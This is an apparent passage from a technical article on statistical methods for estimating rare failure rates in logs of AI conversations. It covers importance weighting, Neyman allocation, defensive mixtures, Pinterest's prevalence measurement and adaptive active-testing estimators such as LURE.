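Judging only the medium and high groups can't give a failure rate for the whole log. An unbiased estimate requires every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, though risky ones can have a much higher chance than the rest. Poorly chosen probabilities can make the estimate less precise than one from a uniform sample of the same size.

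### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose the evaluator draws a sample without repeats, and conversation i has probability π_i of ending up in it. Let b_i be 1 if the conversation is a failure and 0 otherwise. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ b_i/π_i,

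where N is the number of conversations in the log and the sum runs over the sampled ones. A conversation with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 conversations, standing in for 19 others that the sample missed.

This estimate is unbiased because conversation i adds b_i/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds b_i. Adding these averages over all N conversations and dividing by N gives the true failure rate, p. Montaquila and Kalton use the same argument in *Sampling from Finite Populations* to show that the weight has to be 1/π_i.

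In the worked population, suppose the evaluator samples 675 conversations from the low group, 225 from the medium group and 100 from the high group. The chances of selection are 0.71%, 5% and 20%, and the weights are 141, 20 and 5. If the judge finds no failures in the low group, two in the medium group and 21 in the high group, the estimate is

(2 × 20 + 21 × 5)/100,000 = 0.145%,

which is close to the true 0.164%. The plain share of failures in the sample, 2.3%, is 14 times the true rate.

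If the risk score ranks conversations badly, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased, because the weights correct for the uneven selection. The proof does require that every conversation has a nonzero chance of being selected and that the recorded chances are the real ones. If reviewers skip some selected conversations because they are very long or upsetting, those conversations had a lower chance of being judged than the evaluator recorded, and the estimate will be biased.

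The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* is for samples in which each draw is independent and may pick a conversation that an earlier draw already picked. If each draw picks conversation i with probability q_i, the estimate from n draws is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ b_i/(N q_i).

One draw contributes Σ q_i × b_i/(N q_i) = p on average, so this estimator is unbiased too. A conversation drawn twice counts twice, though the judge only needs to read it once. When every conversation's chance of selection is small, π_i is close to n·q_i and the two estimators nearly agree. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) relies on this approximation when it applies the Hansen–Hurwitz formula to samples drawn without repeats. The approximation fails for conversations that the design is almost certain to select, where n·q_i can exceed 1.

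### Dividing the budget among groups

The simplest uneven design uses one sampling rate per group. Let W_h be group h's share of the log, p_h its failure rate and n_h the number of conversations the evaluator judges from it. The weighted estimate is the sum of each group's observed failure rate multiplied by W_h, and its variance is

Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h, with S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where S_h is the standard deviation of the outcomes within the group. (This ignores a small gain from never judging the same conversation twice.)

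*Proportional allocation* samples every group at the same rate. Every conversation then has the same weight, as in a uniform sample, but the number from each group no longer varies by chance. Here this reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.128 to 0.120 percentage points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which conversations fail within each group, and proportional allocation still takes only five conversations from the high group.

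To do better, the evaluator can ask how much one more judgement would help in each group. Raising n_h by one reduces the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If that figure is larger in one group than in another, moving a judgement there lowers the total variance. The best allocation is therefore the one where the figure is equal in every group, which happens when

n_h is proportional to W_h S_h.

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), although Tschuprow had published the result in 1923. Each group gets judgements in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, so large groups and groups with hard-to-predict outcomes get more. For the three groups, the products are 95,000 × 0.0141 = 1,343; 4,500 × 0.0995 = 448; and 500 × 0.4 = 200, so 1,000 judgements divide into 675, 225 and 100.

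| Allocation of 1,000 judgements | Low | Medium | High | Expected failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (average numbers) | 950 | 45 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.128 |
| Proportional | 950 | 45 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.120 |
| Neyman | 675 | 225 | 100 | 22 | 0.063 |
| Equal | 334 | 333 | 333 | 70 | 0.078 |
| Failure search with a reserve | 200 | 300 | 500 | 103 | 0.098 |

Neyman allocation halves the standard error, and the evaluator finds 22 failures instead of one or two. A uniform sample would need about 4,100 judgements, roughly four times as many, to reach the same standard error.

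The last two rows suggest that the exact allocation matters less than one might expect. Splitting the budget equally requires no knowledge of the failure rates, but its standard error is only about a quarter above the minimum, and it finds three times as many failures. The allocation from the end of the previous section was meant for finding failures, but it also has a smaller standard error than a uniform sample. Its 200 judgements in the low group are enough to make the estimate unbiased, although one failure there would add 0.475 points to the estimate, nearly three times the true overall rate.

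#### When the evaluator does not know the standard deviations

Neyman's rule uses each group's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, therefore consider the rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models. They use proportional allocation between groups and sample unevenly by score within each group. With 100 labels, this combined method was about nine times as efficient as uniform sampling on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where their model made errors on about 1% of images. Results on other datasets were mixed. On a smaller digits dataset, importance sampling without groups was 3.4 times as efficient as uniform sampling, compared with 2.2 times for the combined method.

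Their objection seems too strong for an evaluator whose risk score gives even a rough failure rate for each group, because the rule still works well when those rates are far off. Suppose the evaluator believes that the low group's failure rate is 0.005%, a quarter of the true rate. The rule then assigns 509, 339 and 152 judgements to the three groups, and the standard error rises only from 0.063 to 0.066 points. The evaluator could also estimate the standard deviations as the results come in, which the next section covers.

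In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained their estimates from a cheaper model. They had it answer each benchmark question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the answers disagreed. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam-style questions, the mean squared error was 91% of uniform sampling's with proportional allocation, 84% with their approximate Neyman allocation, and 83% with an allocation using the target model's true standard deviations. Across four benchmarks, their method saved an average of 23% of the labels.

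This is far less than the fourfold saving in the worked population, mainly because the groups differed less. Wrong answers are common on hard benchmarks, and a group that fails half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, less than twice the 0.3 of a group that fails a tenth of the time. In the worked population, the high group's standard deviation is 28 times the low group's. The gain from uneven sampling depends on how well the score separates conversations that rarely fail from those that often do.

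#### When some conversations cost more to judge

A 60-turn conversation takes longer to read than a two-turn one, and an AI judge charges more for it. If one judgement in group h costs c_h, the evaluator should equalise the reduction in variance per dollar, W_h²S_h²/(c_h n_h²). This gives

n_h proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h.

Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, derives this rule and an exact version for whole numbers. The exact version adds one unit at a time to whichever group offers the largest reduction per dollar. Rounding the ideal allocation instead makes little difference with samples of hundreds, but it can push a very small sample over budget. In one of Wright's examples, rounding gives four units from each of three groups, which costs $56 when the budget is $55.

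Suppose judging a conversation costs $1 in the low group, $2 in the medium group and $4 in the high group, and the budget is $1,000. Under the cost-adjusted rule, the budget covers about 565, 133 and 42 judgements in those groups, and the standard error is 0.075 points. Under the original Neyman proportions, it covers 442, 147 and 66, and the standard error is 0.078. The adjustment therefore lowers the standard error only slightly, and it reduces the expected number of failures found from about 15 to 10. An evaluator who also wants examples of failures might reasonably skip the adjustment.

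### Long conversations

Sampling can also be uneven by accident. Logs often store one message per row, and the easiest way to sample them is to pick random rows and read the conversations they belong to. A conversation with 40 turns is then ten times as likely to be selected as one with four. If long conversations fail more often, the estimated failure rate will be too high.

Suppose 90% of conversations have four turns and fail 0.1% of the time, while 10% have 40 turns and fail 1% of the time. The failure rate per conversation is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. The long conversations contain 53% of all turns, so if conversations are sampled by picking turns at random, long ones make up about 53% of the sample. The share of failures in that sample is 0.57% on average, about three times the true rate.

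The correction is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator with q_i equal to the conversation's number of turns, L_i, divided by the total number of turns in the log. Each sampled failure then counts as

(average number of turns per conversation)/L_i

instead of one. In the example, the average is 7.6 turns, so a short conversation has a weight of 1.9 and a long one has a weight of 0.19, which brings the average estimate back to 0.19%. L_i has to be the conversation's full length in the log, even if the judge reads only part of it.

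None of this applies if the claim is about turns, as it was for Williams and colleagues. Montaquila and Kalton describe a related design in which survey organisations deliberately select clusters with probability proportional to their size, then take the same number of units from each. In a log, this would mean selecting conversations with probability proportional to their length and judging one random turn from each, which gives every turn the same chance of being judged.

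Long conversations are more likely to contain a failure, which is a reason to sample them more often, but they also cost more to judge. If the risk of failure and the cost of judging both grow in proportion to length, the two effects cancel in the cost-adjusted rule, and length alone is no reason to sample a conversation more or less often.

### Sampling in proportion to risk, or to its square root

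A risk score usually gives each conversation its own number, so the evaluator can use it without forming groups. The evaluator can make each conversation's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk, so that one with a 20% risk is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as one with a 0.02% risk. This finds many failures, but it estimates the failure rate no more precisely than a uniform sample does.

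Let r_i be the predicted risk of failure for conversation i. Assume that every r_i is above zero and that the predictions are accurate on average, so that 1% of the conversations with r_i = 1% are failures. Each draw picks conversation i with probability proportional to r_i^a. Setting a = 0 gives uniform sampling, and a = 1 gives sampling in proportion to risk.

One draw contributes b_i/(N q_i) to the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate. The variance of this contribution is its average square minus p². Because b_i is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the average square is

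(1/N²) Σ r_i/q_i = (average of r^a) × (average of r^(1−a)),

where both averages run over the whole log. Swapping a and 1 − a only changes the order of the two factors. With a = 0, the first factor is 1 and the second is p. With a = 1, the first is p and the second is 1. The average square is p in both cases, so after n draws both designs have a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

The product is smallest when a = ½, where it equals the square of the average of √r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other selection probabilities do better, even ones that are not powers of r. For independent draws, the best selection probabilities are therefore proportional to the square root of the risk.

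The table shows 1,000 independent draws from the population in the worked example. There are fewer distinct failures than failures drawn because some conversations are drawn more than once.

| Chance proportional to | Low | Medium | High | Failures drawn | Different failures | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r⁰ (uniform) | 950 | 45 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.128 |
| r^¼ | 865 | 109 | 26 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.077 |
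| r^½ (square root) | 666 | 223 | 111 | 25 | 22 | 0.064 |
| r^¾ | 354 | 315 | 331 | 69 | 52 | 0.077 |
| r¹ (risk) | 116 | 274 | 610 | 125 | 73 | 0.128 |

Sampling in proportion to risk draws 76 times as many failures as uniform sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. It makes 610 draws from a high-risk group that holds 0.5% of the log and 116 from the low-risk group that holds 95%. One failure in the low-risk group would then add 0.82 percentage points to the estimate, which is five times the true failure rate.

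The square-root rule gives almost the same allocation as Neyman's rule, which uses √(r(1 − r)) instead of √r, because 1 − r is close to 1 unless the risk is high. In the table, a power of ¾ has the same standard error as a power of ¼ but finds eight times as many different failures, so an evaluator who moves away from the square root should move towards higher powers.

Textbooks on importance sampling often give a different optimum. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) states that the ideal design for a rare event samples only the cases where the event occurs, in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. This would reduce the variance to zero, but it requires the evaluator to know already which conversations fail. The square root appears because the score predicts only a probability of failure.

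Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, find a more general square-root rule for when every item has a cheap rating and the evaluator must decide which items also need an expensive one. The best probability of buying the expensive rating for an item is proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error, capped at 100%. If the cheap rating is "no failure" for every conversation, its expected squared error is the probability of failure, and the rule becomes the one above.

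### Rare failures with large weights

The standard error of 0.063 points under Neyman allocation is correct but misleading about what a single sample will look like. Each conversation sampled from the low group stands for 141, so one failure in that group's sample adds 0.14 points to the estimate, nearly the whole true rate of 0.164%. The 675 draws from that group contain 0.135 failures on average, so about one sample in eight has any.

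| Failures found in the low group | Share of samples | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0.145% |
| One | 12% | 0.286% |
| Two or more | 0.8% | 0.43% or more |

The estimate is unbiased because the rare high results balance the many slightly low ones. A single run will probably miss all 19 failures in the low group. An evaluator who runs the evaluation every week will see the rate appear to double every couple of months by chance.

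The textbook 95% interval is also misleading. When a sample contains no failures from the low group, that group's estimated variance is zero, and the estimated standard error for the whole log is typically about 0.036 points instead of 0.063. Over repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time. When it misses, it is almost always too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety claim.

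It would be more honest to report the low group separately. The evaluator could estimate that failures in the medium and high groups make up about 0.145% of the log, with an interval, and then give an upper bound for the low group. By the rule of three, 675 draws with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.44% in the low group, which would add up to 0.42 percentage points to the overall rate. Uneven sampling improves the estimate but weakens any guarantee about the conversations it samples less. A uniform sample with 950 draws from the low group and no failures would lower the bound on that group's contribution to 0.30 points.

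The problem gets worse when the risk score is wrong about particular conversations. Liu and colleagues first gave each question its own selection probability and weight, based on the cheaper model's uncertainty, but this did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions that were easy for the cheaper model but not for the target model. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were had very large weights and dominated the estimate. Giving all questions in a group the same weight avoided this. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro had a similar result on a small breast-cancer dataset, where importance sampling by score did slightly worse than uniform sampling and adding groups made it 1.65 times as efficient.

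### Effective sample size

A common way to check for this problem is to calculate the effective sample size from the weights. Suppose the outcomes have the same variance, S², whatever their weights. A weighted average then has a variance of S² Σw²/(Σw)², while an unweighted average of m conversations has a variance of S²/m. Setting the two equal gives Kish's formula,

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw².

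The effective sample size equals the sample size when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates. For the Neyman allocation, it is about 743 for a sample of 1,000.

Kish's formula doesn't capture the fourfold saving because it ignores any relationship between the weights and the outcomes. Neyman allocation gives small weights to the conversations whose outcomes vary most, so 1,000 judgements estimate the failure rate as precisely as 4,100 uniform ones. For a question unrelated to risk, such as what share of conversations are in Spanish, the effective sample size is about 743, so uneven sampling loses some precision there.

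Sampling in proportion to risk gives a Kish effective sample size of only about 128 from 1,000 draws, but it estimates the failure rate as precisely as 1,000 uniform draws would. A low value is therefore a warning about large weights, and the evaluator should compare it with the number of failures found and the width of the interval before judging a design poor.

### Mixing in uniform draws

The weights can be kept under control by making some of the draws uniform. With probability L, a draw picks any conversation in the log with equal chance. Otherwise it uses the risk-based probabilities, g_i. The overall chance of picking conversation i is

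q_i = L/N + (1 − L)g_i.

A conversation's relative weight is its chance under uniform sampling, 1/N, divided by q_i. Since q_i is at least L/N, the relative weight is at most 1/L. A conversation therefore counts for at most ten uniform draws when L = 0.1 and at most two when L = 0.5, even if its score was badly wrong.

Hesterberg calls this a *defensive mixture*. He generally uses L between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the risk-based part is less trustworthy, and reports that results are not very sensitive to L unless it is close to zero. Even with a bad score, the cap keeps the variance to at most about 1/L times that of a uniform sample, so half-uniform sampling can at worst double it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same method to bound the weights when estimating very low error rates of language models.

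In the worked population, uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to risk each have a standard error of 0.128 points with 1,000 draws. With the same number of draws, a half-and-half mixture of the two has a standard error of 0.069, which is close to the best possible. The uniform half covers the low group, where sampling by risk is weak, and the risk-based half covers the high group, where uniform sampling is weak. The mixture draws about 63 failures, 48 of them distinct, roughly twice as many as the square-root rule. One failure in the low group adds 0.18 points to the estimate, compared with 0.82 under sampling by risk alone. The mixture suits an evaluator who wants both an estimate and a collection of failures, and it is easy to explain.

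The estimate can still be unstable even with weights capped at 1/L. With 1,000 draws and L = 0.1, a single failure with the maximum weight of 10 would add one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. The evaluator has to consider the budget and the expected failure rate when setting L.

Hesterberg also compared dividing the weighted number of failures by the known size of the log, as in the formulas above, with dividing it by the sum of the weights in the sample. Dividing by the sum is usually less accurate for rare events, although it makes the weights add up to 1. In a simulation that estimated a 1% probability from 40 draws, it made the mean squared error about 60 times larger. When 10% of the draws came from the target distribution, the difference shrank to a factor of three. An evaluator with a complete log knows its size and should normally divide by that.

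### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which estimates the share of each day's content views that went to posts that broke a given policy. The system samples posts and weights them by views, so the results don't apply directly to conversations. But the sampling problem is very similar, with a large log, rare violations, a cheap score for every item and an expensive judge.

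Each post receives a selection weight of

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

and its chance of selection in one draw is this weight divided by the sum over all posts. The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours widely seen and risky posts, and the small constant ε keeps every viewed post's chance above zero. New posts may not have a score yet, and leaving them out would bias the estimate. Pinterest instead gives them a substitute, such as the day's median score. The substitute can be wrong without causing bias, since the estimator only needs to know the chance of selection that resulted from it.

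A multimodal language model judges the sampled posts. The estimate is a ratio of two Hansen–Hurwitz sums,

Σ(views × b/q) / Σ(views × 1/q),

where b is 1 for a violation and q is the post's chance of selection in one draw. The top estimates the number of violating views and the bottom estimates the total number of views. When Pinterest knows the exact total from its logs, it can use that instead. The same sample also provides estimates for individual countries or parts of the site, because Pinterest stores how many of each sampled post's views came from each.

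#### What the score adds

Dobi and colleagues found that, in production, sampling by views times score instead of views alone made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

| Policy area | Increase in the share of violations | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

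Dobi and colleagues conclude that Pinterest needs fewer labels for a given interval width. Finding more violations in a sample does not guarantee this, and sampling in proportion to risk is a counterexample. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, and the production results do not include interval widths for the two methods. The direct evidence for better precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 draws, adding the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, the same effect as more than tripling the number of labels.

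This is consistent with the proof that sampling in proportion to risk gains nothing, because the simulated score is not a probability and understates the differences in risk. Under the simulation's score distributions, a post with a score of 0.2 has about 38 times the odds of a violation of a post with a score of 0.1, but is only twice as likely to be sampled for the same number of views. Sampling in proportion to this score therefore favors risky posts much less than sampling in proportion to risk would. An evaluator should check how a score relates to actual failure rates before choosing an exponent.

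In the same simulation, raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, although Kish's effective sample size dropped to 8% of the number of draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

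They also made the simulated score less accurate, as might happen when a safety model becomes outdated. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest monitors both the effective sample size and the number of violations in the sample because the latter fell.

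The table gives each detectable change as a proportion of the area's average rate. Each is a difference between two seven-day averages that has an 80% chance of being detected. For policy area C, 140,000 labels over two weeks are enough to detect a change from, say, 0.100% to 0.105%. An evaluator with 1,000 judgements could not expect to detect a change nearly that small. Pinterest can afford these samples because labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review, a saving separate from the one due to sampling. Dobi and colleagues add that daily changes in many policy areas are due more to labelling decisions and shifts in topic than to sampling error, so more labels alone would not make the figures more reliable.

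#### Reusing the labels

Pinterest also reuses the labelled samples to evaluate changes to its product. Xu and colleagues divide the model scores into bands, estimate the share of target content in each band from the daily samples, and apply those shares to the views in each experiment. The method requires no new labels, and Pinterest uses it for about 100 experiments a day. In about 300 checks, its 95% interval contained the directly measured estimate 92% of the time.

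An evaluator could apply the same method to conversations by estimating the failure rate in each risk group once, then applying those rates to next month's log. That works only if the failure rate within each group stays the same. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content, and the method estimated a 27% reduction in one category, compared with 19% by direct measurement. An evaluator who updates the AI system would take a larger risk, because the update may change how often conversations with a given score fail.

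## Choosing the next conversation from earlier results

The designs in the previous section fix every conversation's chance of selection before the judge reads anything. They work well when the risk score gives even a rough idea of where failures are. When it does not, the evaluator can choose later conversations using the first few hundred judgements, which may be a better guide. However, the usual ways of computing a failure rate give wrong answers when earlier results determine which conversations are chosen.

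### Why the plain average is biased

Suppose a group of conversations has a true failure rate of 10%. The evaluator judges five of them, drops the group if all five pass, and otherwise continues to 100. The chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the recorded failure rate is then zero. In the other 41% of cases, the recorded rate averages 10.7%. The overall average is 4.4%, less than half the true rate.

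This makes the estimated failure rates too low on average. If a group shows too few failures at the start, the evaluator stops sampling it and nothing corrects the low figure, whereas if it shows too many, another 95 conversations pull the rate back towards 10%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this happens under a broad class of rules that favour whichever group has the highest average so far. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the bias for common bandit algorithms, the family that includes Thompson sampling, and shows that it also distorts confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

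The estimated failure rate for the whole log can be too high or too low. Suppose the group above makes up half the log and the other half is a group with a 1% failure rate, so the true overall rate is 5.5%. The evaluator applies the same rule to both groups. The mean of the two recorded rates is 2.2% on average. Pooling all the judged conversations gives about 8.4% over many repetitions, because the evaluator judges 44 conversations from the first group on average and only ten from the second.

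### Weighting each draw by its chance given the past

The bias disappears if the evaluator gives every group some chance of further evaluation and weights the results by the inverse of that chance. After a start with no failures, the evaluator could toss a coin, judge the other 95 conversations only on heads, and count each failure among them twice. Across all runs, the estimate is zero in 30%, averages 19% in another 30%, and averages 10.7% in the remaining 41%, so the overall average is exactly 10%. Continuing with a one-in-ten chance and counting each of those later failures ten times is also unbiased, but about one run in 17 would produce an estimate near 95%.

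The general version works one draw at a time. At step t, the evaluator picks conversation i with probability q_t(i), which may depend on all the earlier results. The draw contributes

φ_t = b_i/(N q_t(i)),

as in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator from the previous section. Given the earlier results, the probabilities are known numbers, so φ_t averages p for the same reason as before. However the earlier draws turned out, the next term is correct on average, and so is the mean of all n terms.

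The running sum of the errors φ_t − p is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game, in which a gambler can change the stakes after every round based on all earlier results and still have an expected profit of zero. The errors are uncorrelated because each one averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. The variance of the estimate is therefore the sum of the average variance of the error at each step, divided by n², as it would be for independent draws.

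Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to set each conversation's probability of selection, and importance weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. For this to work, the evaluator has to set and record the probabilities before each draw, fix the sample size n in advance, and leave every conversation some chance of selection. Always choosing the conversation with the highest score violates the last condition because it gives the others no chance.

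Thompson sampling can be used with importance weighting, although it takes extra work. In each round, the evaluator has to calculate every category's chance of producing the highest random draw, usually by simulating the draws thousands of times. If a category's chance has fallen to 0.1%, a single failure found there gets a very large weight, so it still makes sense to choose some conversations uniformly at random.

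### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced a widely used version of this idea for measuring a model's errors on a large pool of unlabelled examples. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts what the correct labels will be. It serves as a risk score that can improve during the evaluation:

1. The surrogate predicts the loss, a measure of error, on every example without a label.
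2. The evaluator draws one example, with a probability that depends on the predicted loss.
3. A person labels the example, and the evaluator records the true loss and a weight.
4. The evaluator retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set of labels and returns to the first step.

Kossen and colleagues warn against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because the surrogate's predictions would then always match the tested model's. In their experiments, even random forests, which are much simpler, helped evaluate neural networks because the two kinds of model make different mistakes. This is a reason not to base a conversation's risk score only on the tested system's ratings of its own replies.

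The draws are without repeats, which complicates the weights. After m − 1 draws, N − m + 1 conversations remain. The evaluator already knows the outcomes of the judged ones, so only the remaining ones need estimating. Adding the failures found so far to b/q for the next draw gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of failures. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, is a weighted average of the M estimates that M draws produce in this way, after dividing each by N. Written in terms of individual conversations, it is

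p̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m b_m, with v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1],

where b_m is the outcome of the m-th draw and q_m is the probability with which the evaluator chose that conversation. Under uniform sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero, and every conversation has a weight of 1. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) makes allowance for conversations already judged, and shrinks the corrections when the sample covers much of the pool. With 1,000 draws from the worked population of 100,000, it always lies between 0.99 and 1, so LURE and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator are nearly the same.

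Kossen and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to the expected loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means sampling in proportion to risk. The previous section showed that this is no more precise than uniform sampling when the predictions are accurate on average. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, this equals the square root of the risk, and an evaluator who counts failures should prefer this method.

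#### A cheap surrogate for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt at the start and never updated it. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model, and the tested model did not have to process the whole pool. On four text-classification datasets, with up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 25–50% lower than with uniform sampling, and the median reduction was 32%.

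With a fixed surrogate, the method is hardly adaptive, because the sampling probabilities change only as judged examples leave the pool. The gain comes from a good score, not from learning during the evaluation. An evaluator who already has a useful risk score could probably get most of this gain with the fixed designs in the previous section.

Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resample the weighted losses already observed and measure how much the average varies. This has no theoretical guarantee, because the losses in an adaptive sample depend on one another. After the first 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals for the mean squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time in most runs. When failures are rare, the sample may contain none from the low-risk group. No resample will then contain one either, and the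 estimated error will be too small. The rarest class in their datasets was hate speech, at 11% of the examples.

### Correcting a prediction instead of starting from zero

The estimators so far use predictions only to decide what to sample. The evaluator can also use them in the estimate itself. If r_i is the predicted risk for conversation i, one draw contributes

φ_t = (average of r over the whole log) + (b_i − r_i)/(N q_t(i)).

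The first part is the failure rate the predictions imply. The second is a weighted correction based on the prediction error, b_i − r_i, for the conversation just judged. Given the earlier results, the correction has expected value p minus the first part, so the two parts together have expected value p even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions make b_i − r_i small, which reduces the variance.

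Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this correction with LURE. They multiply the prediction's contribution by a number λ, where λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. If the predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, full correction (λ = 1) helps when the estimates computed from them have a correlation above one half, and half correction (λ = 0.5) helps when the correlation is above one quarter. If λ is too large, the estimate is worse than LURE's. In their tests on numerical tables and images, the method was more accurate than earlier ones, and its intervals reached the intended coverage with fewer labels.

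#### Factorized Active Querying

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports the largest gains for language models. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions when older models have already answered many of them.

A statistical model represents each old model's abilities by a list of numbers, u, and what each question requires by another list, v. The predicted probability of a correct answer is σ(u·v), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and σ converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. The new model's list starts as the average of the old models' lists. Each answer from the new model updates its list, which changes the predictions for all the other questions. The estimate uses the prediction-plus-correction formula, with correct answers instead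 of failures.

The choice of the next question combines three rules:

- The main rule samples in proportion to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the predicted chance of a correct answer. This favours questions with uncertain outcomes, for the same reason as Neyman allocation. Wu and colleagues prove that it minimises the variance if the predictions are exactly right.
- Early on, an active-learning rule favours questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty about the new model's overall accuracy. Its share of the mixture declines to zero as the evaluation proceeds.
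- A fixed share of the draws, 5% by default, is uniform, which limits the weights.

Wu and colleagues also make the sampling probabilities more even at the start, when the predictions are least reliable. They sample with replacement, even though asking the same question twice adds no information. In a variant that removed used questions but kept the old formulas, the recorded probabilities no longer matched the actual ones, and interval coverage fell substantially at moderate and large budgets. LURE avoids this problem because its weights account for the shrinking pool.

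The test covered about 2,200 newer models from a public leaderboard, with about 2,200 older ones as history and 100 repetitions per new model. With the full history, the effective sample size, measured by the width of the interval, was four to five times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best competing method. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions, 1,500 queries chosen by the method gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 chosen uniformly. Interval coverage was close to the intended 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and did not vary systematically with a model's accuracy or release date.

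The gain depends heavily on the earlier results. With only 0.1% of them available, the advantage over the best competing method was small and vanished at the two largest budgets. For a benchmark with no earlier results, Wu and colleagues transferred what they had learned from MMLU-Pro, and the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. These figures exclude the extra queries on other models needed to tune the method.

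#### How far the guarantee goes

The estimate is unbiased at any budget, but its confidence interval is only approximate in a finite sample because it relies on a central limit theorem for martingales. Wu and colleagues considered a simple interval with a finite-sample guarantee, based on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. At 1,200 queries its half-width was 1.57, which exceeds the width of the possible range from 0 to 1.

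The reason is that this inequality uses only the largest possible error in one draw, not the typical one. With 5% uniform draws, a weight can reach 20. The half-width is then about

20 × √(2 ln(40)/1,200) = 1.57.

Making half the draws uniform caps the weights at 2. Even then, a version of the inequality for terms between 0 and 2 gives a half-width of 8.6 percentage points after 1,000 draws, which is far too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 0.164%. Wu and colleagues note that sharper bounds may be possible, and the betting method below is one way to get them.

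Including predictions in the estimate also reduces the standard error much less for rare failures than on a benchmark. With 1,000 draws from the worked population and the square-root rule, including perfectly accurate group failure rates lowers the standard error only from 0.064 to 0.063 percentage points. Subtracting a prediction of 0.02% from the outcome changes almost nothing, even when the conversation fails. On a benchmark, a question that the new model is 95% likely to answer correctly contributes very little variance once the estimate includes that prediction.

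### When individual weights do worse than uniform sampling

Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about individual weights. They adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues to models that write out full answers and tried two scores, but their versions of LURE did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks (see the previous section).

The first score measured how uncertain the cheaper model was about each successive word. That score treats two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement, and modern models are often so confident that the scores barely differ. The second score compared the meanings of ten answers and ignored phrasing, but LURE still failed. Liu and colleagues therefore blame the individual weights as well as the score.

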